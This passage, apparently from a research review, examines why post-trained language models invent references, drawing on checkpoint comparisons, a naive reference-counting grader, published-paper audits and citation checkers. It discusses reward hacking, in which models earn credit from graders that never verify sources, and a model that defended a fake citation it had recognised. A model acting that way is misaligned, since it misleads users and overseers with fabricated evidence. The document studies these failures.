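Asking for citations did the most harm on well-known works, where models should have had the least need to invent anything. A likely reason is that each question has one obvious source, but the prompt requires at least two. Where no source existed, asking for a longer answer did more harm than asking for citations.

Allowing uncertainty cut fabrication to about 14% or less for every kind of question. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, saw a similar response in one open model, gpt-oss-20b. When they demanded exactly three DOIs (the identifiers of published articles), it produced them in 25–35% of answers, often with expressions of doubt. When they allowed it to express uncertainty, about three quarters of its answers gave no DOI. They used only 20 questions per condition and checked the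 DOIs' format, not whether the articles existed.

### Before and after post-training

On obscure works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. The registered prediction that fabrication would rise faster on obscure works failed, because it rose at about the same rate on well-known ones. Each stage of post-training multiplied the odds of fabrication by 2.4 overall. That factor was only 1.09 times as large on obscure works, a difference that could be due to chance.

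Naboulsi had planned to use 23 checkpoints but at first ran only 12, so the test had about a 27% chance of missing an effect of the expected size. With 15 checkpoints, that chance fell to 17%, and the estimated extra rise in fabrication on obscure works turned slightly negative. Post-training therefore probably did not raise fabrication much more on obscure works than on well-known ones.

Reward hacking might not produce such a concentrated rise, though. A grader who never checks references gives an invented one the same credit on every kind of question, which should lead to more invention on all of them. The broad rise is compatible with reward hacking, but also with explanations that don't involve reward.

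Naboulsi also reports how often each checkpoint cited anything. Dividing the share of fabricated answers by the share of answers with a reference gives a rough idea of how often an answer that cites something contains an invention:

| | Base | After example answers | After preference tuning | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tülu 3 8B:** answers with references | 21% | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| Fabricated answers | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
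| Fabricated, among those with references | 44% | 58% | 64% | 66% |
| **Tülu 3 70B:** answers with references | 19% | 67% | 84% | 84% |
| Fabricated answers | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
| Fabricated, among those with references | 48% | 43% | 48% | 48% |
| **OLMo 2 13B:** answers with references | 5% | 55% | 76% | 76% |
| Fabricated answers | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| Fabricated, among those with references | 62% | 62% | 65% | 64% |

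In two of the three families, post-training made the models cite far more often but barely changed the share of citing answers that contained an invented reference. That share clearly rose only for the smallest model. The base-model figures come from few answers, which may be unusual in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Still, most of the increase in invented references seems to come from the models citing more often.

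The timing suggests that reward hacking can directly explain only part of the rise. Between 60% and 68% of it had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and no grader scores its output. Preference tuning, the stage that depends most directly on graders' choices, added 12 to 16 points, and the last stage added almost nothing. Graders could still have influenced the first stage indirectly if developers chose example answers that looked well sourced, but the study provides no evidence on that.

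### A simulated grader that counts references

Naboulsi next built a deliberately naive grader to see whether it would favor the post-trained models. The grader scores an answer on four surface features: the number of references, how well they follow a standard format, and how plausible the author names and publication venues look. It has no information about whether a reference exists.

Naboulsi trained this grader on 14,400 answers from the Tülu models, half from base models and half from post-trained ones, then tested it on 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo 2. The grader chose the post-trained model's answer over the base model's in 86% of pairs. A small language model trained for the same job did so in 87%.

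That result is less surprising given the make-up of the training set, which suggests that the grader learned which features distinguish post-trained answers from base ones, not which features people like. If so, it would favor post-trained answers in any family where they cite more. The 86% shows that the same surface features mark post-trained answers in both families, but it doesn't measure how a real grader would choose.

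Naboulsi then kept only the 904 pairs in which both answers had the same number of references. The grader tied on 856 of them. Counting ties as half, its preference for post-trained answers fell to 51.6%. Naboulsi concludes that the grader rewarded the number of references and that the other three features added almost nothing.

The conclusion about quantity is sound, but the test had too few informative pairs to show whether plausible names and tidy formatting would sway a grader. OLMo's final model gave no references in about 850 of its 3,600 answers, and its base model gave none in about 95%. So in roughly 800 of the 904 pairs, neither answer had any references for the grader to compare. The grader preferred one answer in only 48 pairs, and it chose the post-trained answer in 38 of them.

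The simulated grader therefore supports only the claim that a grader that gives credit for the number of references without checking them will favor models that invent more of them, because those models cite more. Votes on Search Arena suggest that some real graders do give such credit. The experiment doesn't show that convincing fake scholarship fools graders. It also doesn't show that any reward caused the fabrication, because Naboulsi compared finished checkpoints and didn't vary their training.

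### Other explanations for the rise

Post-trained models may simply be better at following instructions. A model that can't look anything up but is trying to provide "at least two academic citations" will invent some, even if no grader rewarded it for inventing them. Instruction-following also fits the sharp drop when the prompt welcomed uncertainty, and the base models' failure to respond to the request. Naboulsi acknowledges that the control for length doesn't rule out this explanation. Instruction-following could also explain why post-trained models invented references in 34% of cases when the prompt was a bare question, because the questions ask about particular works and answering one invites a reference.

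Another explanation is that training rewards guessing. Naboulsi describes an argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues that hallucinations persist because tests and training give a confident guess a better expected score than an honest "I don't know". Suppose a correct reference earns 1 point, none earns 0 and a wrong one costs *c* points. A model whose reference has a probability *p* of being right gains from guessing when

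*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With a 1-point penalty, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a 3-point penalty, only when it is more than 75% sure.

In Kalai's account, the grader can tell a right answer from a wrong one but doesn't penalize wrong answers enough to make abstaining the better choice. In the reward-hacking account, however, the grader can't tell them apart, so an invented reference earns as much as a real one and guessing always scores better than abstaining, even when *p* is zero. A developer could fix the first problem by changing the scoring, but fixing the second requires checking references.

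Post-training can make models more confident in their factual errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 questions. The post-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors with at least 95% confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number rose from 38 to 596. In a separate experiment on Mistral-7B, limiting how strongly preference tuning could widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers reduced such errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary preference tuning. So at least some of the overconfidence comes from the training objective itself, though neither experiment involved references.

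Reward can also reinforce errors that graders did not intend to reward. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six models on factual questions with a reward for a correct final answer. The models' reasoning often included false facts, for example that Mount Everest is in Arizona, and the reward reinforced the whole response. In later multiple-choice tests, the models picked the false facts from rewarded responses 4.83 points more often than before, compared with 0.17 points for false facts from questions outside the training. They also became less likely to abstain, by 7.23% on average.

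The effect was almost as strong for false facts that the model had taken back in the same response. By the same mechanism, a grader who judges only the answer might still reinforce an invented reference attached to a correct one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Ignorance alone is the least satisfactory explanation, since the base and post-trained models learned from the same original text yet behaved very differently. Naboulsi also found that a simple classifier reading Tülu 3 8B's internal activity, when given one invented and one real reference, could tell which was invented about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on references. The 89% result suggests that training could make use of this difference in internal activity, though it doesn't show that the model recognizes its own inventions.

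### An experiment that changes the reward

To find out whether reward causes the fabrication, Naboulsi writes, researchers would have to change the reward during training. They could start from one model, keep the data the same, and vary only how the grader scores references. The explanations make different predictions about how often the resulting models would invent references when a user asks for some:

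| How training scores references | If reward hacking is the cause | If instruction-following is | If rewarded guessing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reference earns credit, unchecked | Often | Often | Often |
| The grader sees answers with the references removed | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| The grader checks, and an invented reference scores the same as none | Rarely | Often | Often |
| The grader checks, and an invented reference scores worse than none | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

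These predictions are for pure cases, and the truth is probably a mixture. A developer would want to use the last row, but it can't distinguish the explanations, because training that punishes invented references directly should reduce them whatever caused them. The two middle rows are more informative. If removing references before grading made no difference, reward hacking would be a poor explanation. The experiment should also include a version where the example answers for supervised fine-tuning contain only verified references, since most of the rise in Naboulsi's data happened at that stage.

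Wen's comparison of training on approval with training on correctness is the closest anyone has come to testing whether approval training leads to more invented references. The two differed only in the reward, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less when the reward was accurate. But the trained model saw only a fragment of each story, and the researchers didn't count invented quotations under either reward.

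## What happens when graders check references

A grader who checks a reference has to find out whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. Suppose an answer says that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a paper in a medical journal. To check whether the paper exists, the grader searches for its title in a library database and compares the authors, journal and year with the record. To check whether it supports the claim, the grader has to get the paper, find the relevant passage, and decide whether "fewer strokes among patients under 60" is close enough to what the answer says. A paywall can prevent this second check, and two careful graders may disagree about its result.

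### Invalid references in published papers

Peer reviewers know their field and decide what gets published, so they should be among the graders most likely to catch invented references. *GhostCite* checked 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers published at eight leading AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. A program searched for each title in DBLP (a database of computer science papers), then in Google Scholar, then on the open web. It flagged a reference if the closest title it found was less than 90% similar, so a long title could contain a wrong word or two without being flagged. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking the 2,530 flagged references. Of these, 1,301 were real, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Nobody could trace 603 of the invalid references, and the other 136 had wrong details,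 such as a wrong title.

In all, 604 papers (1.07%) had at least one invalid reference. The share stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. About 235 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 had an invalid reference, compared with the 130 expected at the earlier average of 0.89%. The researchers suggest that the rise comes from AI agents that write whole sections with their references. The timing fits, but they can't show that this is the cause. Nearly one paper in a hundred already had an invalid reference before chatbots were in common use, so chatbots didn't create the problem. Sixteen papers cite a well-known method, AugMix, under a title it never had, perhaps because the "cite" button on a conference website supplied the wrong title and other authors copied it.

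These figures are a minimum, because the program compared only titles and would pass a real title with invented authors. The researchers checked 400 of the references that the program had passed and found no such misses. But if 0.75% of the passed references were fabricated, a sample of 400 would still contain none about 5% of the time. That rate would mean about 16,000 misses among 2.2 million references, more than 20 times the number of fabricated references the researchers found. The real number of misses is probably much smaller, but the sample is too small to rule out 16,000.

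### What reviewers and authors do with suspicious references

The same team surveyed researchers and received 94 usable responses. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 18 only skim reference lists and five don't look at them. The most common reason for looking was to find missing related work, with 28 mentions, while only 10 reviewers mentioned checking that the papers exist. Six had never clicked a link in a submission's reference list to see whether the paper was real, and nine did so rarely. Twenty-four had never suspected a submission of containing fake references. They may not have been sent any such submissions, but reviewers who don't look up references have little chance of becoming suspicious.

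Reviewers who find a problem mostly respond according to how serious it is. Of 94 respondents, 61 would put a single citation error, such as a wrong year, in their minor comments, and four would reject the paper. If several citations were wrong or fake, 56 would reject the paper immediately and the other 38 would ask the authors to explain. For a published paper, however, the most common response to a clearly fake reference was to verify it privately and do nothing (40 of 108 answers, with multiple answers allowed), followed by telling the editors (36) and telling the authors (24).

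Authors say they check more. When a chatbot gives them a reference with a broken link, 45 of 75 assume that the paper exists and look for it, 24 assume that it is invented and drop it, and two keep the reference and delete the link. They check less often whether a paper supports their claim than whether it exists. Of 84 respondents, 48 said they always verify that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it, and 38 said they would cite a paper without being able to get the full text. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true figures are probably worse.

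Of 94 respondents, 86 hold authors responsible for the accuracy of references, and only three named reviewers. Reviewers who think this way have little reason to check references themselves. Automatic checks have more support, with 66 respondents definitely wanting conferences to run them on submission.

### A court order that relied on invented cases

Lawyers have a stronger reason to check, because they can lose a case over the other side's references. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a wife asked a Georgia trial judge to reopen her divorce. The judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist and that the husband's lawyer had apparently drafted. When the wife pointed out the invented cases on appeal, the lawyer replied with a brief containing 11 more citations that were either invented or irrelevant, including one supporting a request that she pay the other side's legal fees. In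 June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, called for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500.

The mistake happened even though the judge was an expert and cases are easy to look up. An opponent with something to lose caught it, but usually no such opponent checks a chatbot's answer.

### How an automatic lookup decides

A lookup has to allow for small mistakes, because people and models often get a year or a word of the title wrong, and where it draws the line determines which errors it makes. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, searched three scholarly databases (Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) for references that ten models had written. Each reference received up to 60 points for the words its title shared with the closest match, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A score of 80 or more meant "confirmed", 65 to 79 meant "probable", and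 anything lower counted as invented. These made-up references show how the scoring works:

| Reference in the answer | Title | Authors | Year | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, all details right | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | Confirmed |
| Real title and year, another paper's authors | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 | Confirmed |
| Real paper, half the title words match | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 | Probable |
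| Invented title, 40% like a real one by the same authors | 24 | 20 | 20 | 64 | Invented |

In the second row the lookup confirms a paper that nobody wrote. Naboulsi would class that reference as fabricated, because it identifies no actual work, but would count a reference to a real paper with the wrong year or journal as real. Naser's main results treat the "probable" group as invented, so they count some real papers with garbled details as invented. To test the pipeline, Naser had GPT-4.1 mini search the web for 225 of the references, 75 from each group. It found all of the "confirmed" ones, 71 of the "probable" ones and eight of those the lookup had classed as invented, but no person repeated the check.

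A missing record can also mean that the database doesn't cover that kind of source. Academic databases don't include American case law, so Naboulsi looked up legal references in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, and labeled any without a match "unverifiable" instead of "fabricated". After the database lookups, 35.4% of the 40,840 references in that study were labeled unverifiable. On a hand-checked sample, the lookups alone gave the right label only 46% of the time.

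### Models asked whether a reference is real

A model that can search the web might resolve the cases that a database can't. The *GhostCite* team showed each of 13 models 100 references from its study of published papers, 50 valid and 50 invalid, one at a time. The prompt asked whether the title, authors, year and venue together matched a real publication. On average the models were right 38% of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50%. These are some of the results, with the share of flags that were right calculated on the assumption that every reply was a yes or a no:

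| Model | Valid references accepted | Invalid references flagged | Right overall | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 56% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 8 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 36% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 35% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 32% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 27% | 28% |

ERNIE had the best score because it labeled almost everything invalid, including 44 of the 50 valid references. The researchers report 100% "precision" on invalid references, but that figure is the share of invalid references it flagged. Only 50 of its 94 flags were correct, barely better than flagging references at random.

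An inability to tell valid references from invalid ones can't alone explain scores below 50%. A model with that problem would accept both kinds equally often, but the average model accepted 30% of the valid references and 54% of the invalid ones. One possible reason is that the valid references were unusually hard to find. The researchers chose them from references they had verified by hand, and if they drew on the 1,301 that their program had wrongly flagged, many would be real papers with garbled titles. Invalid references, meanwhile, can look legitimate, like the AugMix one, which has over 200 citations on Google Scholar. The team may also have scored unreadable replies as wrong, which would lower the scores on both kinds of reference. The paper doesn't resolve either question.

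### Why some checkers did much better

Other model checkers did far better, but the percentages come from very different tests. The last column shows what a checker would have scored by always giving the more common verdict:

| Checker | What it had to work with | What it judged | Right | Always the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite*, average of 13 models | A search setting that may not have worked | 50 valid and 50 invalid references | 38% | 50% |
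| Naboulsi, databases only | Five databases | 50 references, 88% of them real | 46% | 88% |
| Naboulsi, databases and a model | The same, plus web search and access to pages | The same 50 | 96% | 88% |
| Naboulsi, harder sample | The same | 150 references, with more invented ones | 72% | 55% |
| Colombian law, GPT-5.4 | An expert's answer to each question | Answers that cite a legal provision | 91% | Perhaps 75–95% |

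Tools probably explain most of the difference. *GhostCite* turned on web search through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, but warns that this may not activate a company's own search system. Another of its experiments suggests that it often didn't. When the 13 models had to write references, 52.7% were invalid without search and extended reasoning, and 54.8% were invalid with them. Models that had looked papers up should have invented far fewer, so the 38% may mostly measure what models remember about obscure papers. Naboulsi's checker recorded an average of about two units of checking effort per reference. When it overruled the databases and declared a reference real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases.

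The prompts also set different tasks. *GhostCite* asked for a single yes or no on four details, so a model that noticed a slightly wrong venue had reason to reject a genuine paper. Naboulsi's rule allows a wrong year or venue. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the judge compared each answer with one written by a legal expert. The expert's answer is a great help in deciding whether a provision is the right one, but no such answer is available when a user asks a new question.

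A checker's measured accuracy depends as much on the mix of references as on its tools. Naboulsi's first sample contained only six fabricated references, so labeling every reference real would have scored 88%. The checker scored 96%, a difference of four references that could be chance. The second sample, with 73 fabricated references, is more informative. The checker caught 78% of them, and 78% of the references it flagged were indeed fabricated. This is clearly better than labeling every reference real, though Naboulsi alone supplied all the labels.

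The 91% agreement in the Colombian study has the same weakness. The study also reports agreement corrected for chance (0.88), and the two figures are consistent only if the judge and the legal team (an expert and two students) flagged either fewer than about a quarter of the answers or more than about four fifths. By this rough estimate, a judge that gave every answer the same verdict would have agreed with the team 75% to 95% of the time. A better sign is that the judge never flagged an answer the team considered clean. Every disagreement was therefore a bad citation that the judge missed, so the study's count of bad citations is more likely too low than too high.

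Blocked pages are too rare to explain a gap of tens of percentage points, at least in checks of whether a reference exists. Naboulsi's checker couldn't verify 188 (2.7%) of the 6,852 references that the databases had accepted, and in 45 of those cases it noted that a site had refused access. The rate was highest for medical references, many of which lead to paywalled journals. Some refusals will have gone unrecorded, but even several times as many would not explain the gap.

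A checker's behavior can also change during a run. Partway through Naboulsi's run of 31,980 judgments, the share of references that the checker judged without looking anything up rose from 1.6% to 12.9%, and the share it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49%. It later resumed looking things up, but the share it called fabricated stayed higher, and Naboulsi couldn't establish why. When Naboulsi had it judge 500 references again with identical prompts, about one verdict in six changed, though nearly all of these changes were to or from "unverifiable", and only nine references moved between real and fabricated.

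### False alarms when invented references are rare

A checker's usefulness depends on how common invented references are where it works. If *s* is the share of references that are invalid, then

share of flags that are right = (*s* × share of invalid ones caught) ÷ [(*s* × share of invalid ones caught) + ((1 − *s*) × share of valid ones flagged)]

Suppose a checker catches 78% of invalid references and wrongly flags 1% of valid ones. For a chatbot that invents a fifth of its references, about 95% of the flags would be right. In the conference papers, where *GhostCite* found about one invalid reference in 3,000, fewer than 3% would be right, and the organizers would have to sort through roughly 22,000 false alarms. The team's title search flagged fewer than one valid reference in a thousand, but only 29% of its flags were invalid references, which is why the work took 16 people a month. False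 flags also harm authors, who are wrongly accused of making up sources.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Every checker so far does worst when the source is real but doesn't contain the claim. Naboulsi's checker had a label for real works cited for claims they don't contain, but never used it in 31,980 judgments. Some references probably deserved it, given that 45.2% of the provisions cited in the Colombian study were real but wrong. Presumably the checker confirmed that the work existed and didn't check it for the claim.

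The checker couldn't use CourtListener, and it settled 48.5% of legal references after one lookup, compared with 31.8% of academic and 23.1% of medical ones. It judged 90% of those quickly settled legal references to be real. A single search is likely to confirm that a case of that name exists, but not that the volume and page number belong to it or that the court said what the answer claims. Naboulsi warns that the study may therefore undercount invented legal references.

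Checking that a cited article exists hardly catches any errors in citations of statutes. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three free models in English and Arabic which article of a law governs a given matter. They named the right article 94–100% of the time for the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, but only 7–40% of the time for the Saudi data protection law, whichever language the question was in. Almost all the wrong answers for the Saudi law named one of its 43 existing articles. On questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong articles were within three of the right one. The models also rated their confidence at 0.8 or higher for 91% of their wrong citations, so a grader could not rely on stated confidence to catch the errors either.

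Alrajeh recommends looking up every cited article in the official text before showing it to the user, as the study's scoring program does, and expects this to catch nearly all the errors with little effort. But the scoring program knew the right article for each question. In ordinary use, the program could only fetch the cited article, and somebody would still have to read it to notice that it concerns something else. Showing the text would be worthwhile because it would make this much easier, but chatbot users in earlier experiments rarely opened a source even when shown the link.

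### Signals that need no lookup

Some of the easiest ways to catch fabricated references don't require looking them up. Naser found that when at least three models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time, and when one model repeated a reference in at least two runs of the same prompt, it was real 88.9% of the time. This works because models tend to invent a different reference each time. In *GhostCite*, too, models repeated real titles much more often than invented ones, and the titles that came up most were famous papers. Keeping only repeated references will therefore discard many real but obscure papers, which are often what a specialist wants.

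Agreement between models shows only that a cited work exists, not that it supports the claim. In Alrajeh's study, the models kept returning to the same few articles and gave Article 13 as a wrong answer 12 times. On the Colombian multiple-choice questions, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of all 15 models (84.3% right) did worse than the best single model (90.5%). Several models asked whether a source supports a claim may therefore all make the same mistake.

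Naser also trained a small program to spot invented references from their text alone. Given one invented and one real reference, it would pick out the invented one about 83% of the time when the references came from a model it hadn't seen. That is good enough to decide which references to look up first. Using it to grade answers would be risky, because a developer who trained a model against it would reward references for looking real.

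### Quotations that a program can match

A more direct way to make checking easier is to have the model show its evidence. In 2021 OpenAI's WebGPT collected passages as it browsed the web, and people could see those passages when they compared its answers. The researchers warned that this rewards a model for choosing passages that graders will find convincing, even if the passages don't represent the evidence fairly. A year later DeepMind's GopherCite attached quotations to its answers and restricted what the model could write so that each quotation matched its source word for word. Graders found its answers good and well supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of questions that asked for explanations. When it declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, those figures rose to 90% and 80%.

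Matching text takes very little computation and removes all invented quotations, but it ignores context. If a study reports "no evidence that the drug reduced deaths", the quotation "the drug reduced deaths" matches exactly. The model that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval used real lines from a story out of context to argue for a wrong answer. The GopherCite paper also points out that a claim can have support and still be false, since web pages repeat myths.

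### Judges with tools, and rewards for good citations

Model judges can also look things up themselves. In 2025 Findeis and colleagues gave judges web search and code execution, and compared their choices with those of judges without tools on long factual answers, mathematics and programming. The tools helped in many of the tests but not all. A successful lookup doesn't guarantee a better grade, because the judge may not act on what it finds. Yin and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.6 recognize a fake citation and still stand by the answer that contained it.

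Developers have begun to put such checks into training. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes an AI research agent, a model that searches the web and writes a report, whose training includes a separate reward for citations. The main reward comes from a model judge that scores each report on one criterion at a time. The judge sees the question and the report but not the sources, so an invented study could earn full marks on a criterion such as "gives evidence for the main claim". The citation reward has to make up for the judge's inability to check sources.

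*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also adds a citation reward to its list of criteria, along with rewards for correct format and for using search tools enough. It scores citation quality by checking each claim against the cited sources, which tests whether the sources support the claim as well as whether they exist. If such a score were averaged over only the claims that have citations, a model could raise it by no longer citing sources for its doubtful claims. Averaging over all claims would penalize that but encourage the model to cite something for every sentence.

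It isn't yet clear how much these rewards improve citations. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family scores citation quality in the final report and also assesses the agent's individual searches and page visits. The main comparison is with an agent that received the same reward for the final report but no credit for individual steps. Both agents were rewarded for good citations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that reward. The judge is also a fairly small model, and an agent in training will find the citations the judge wrongly accepts.
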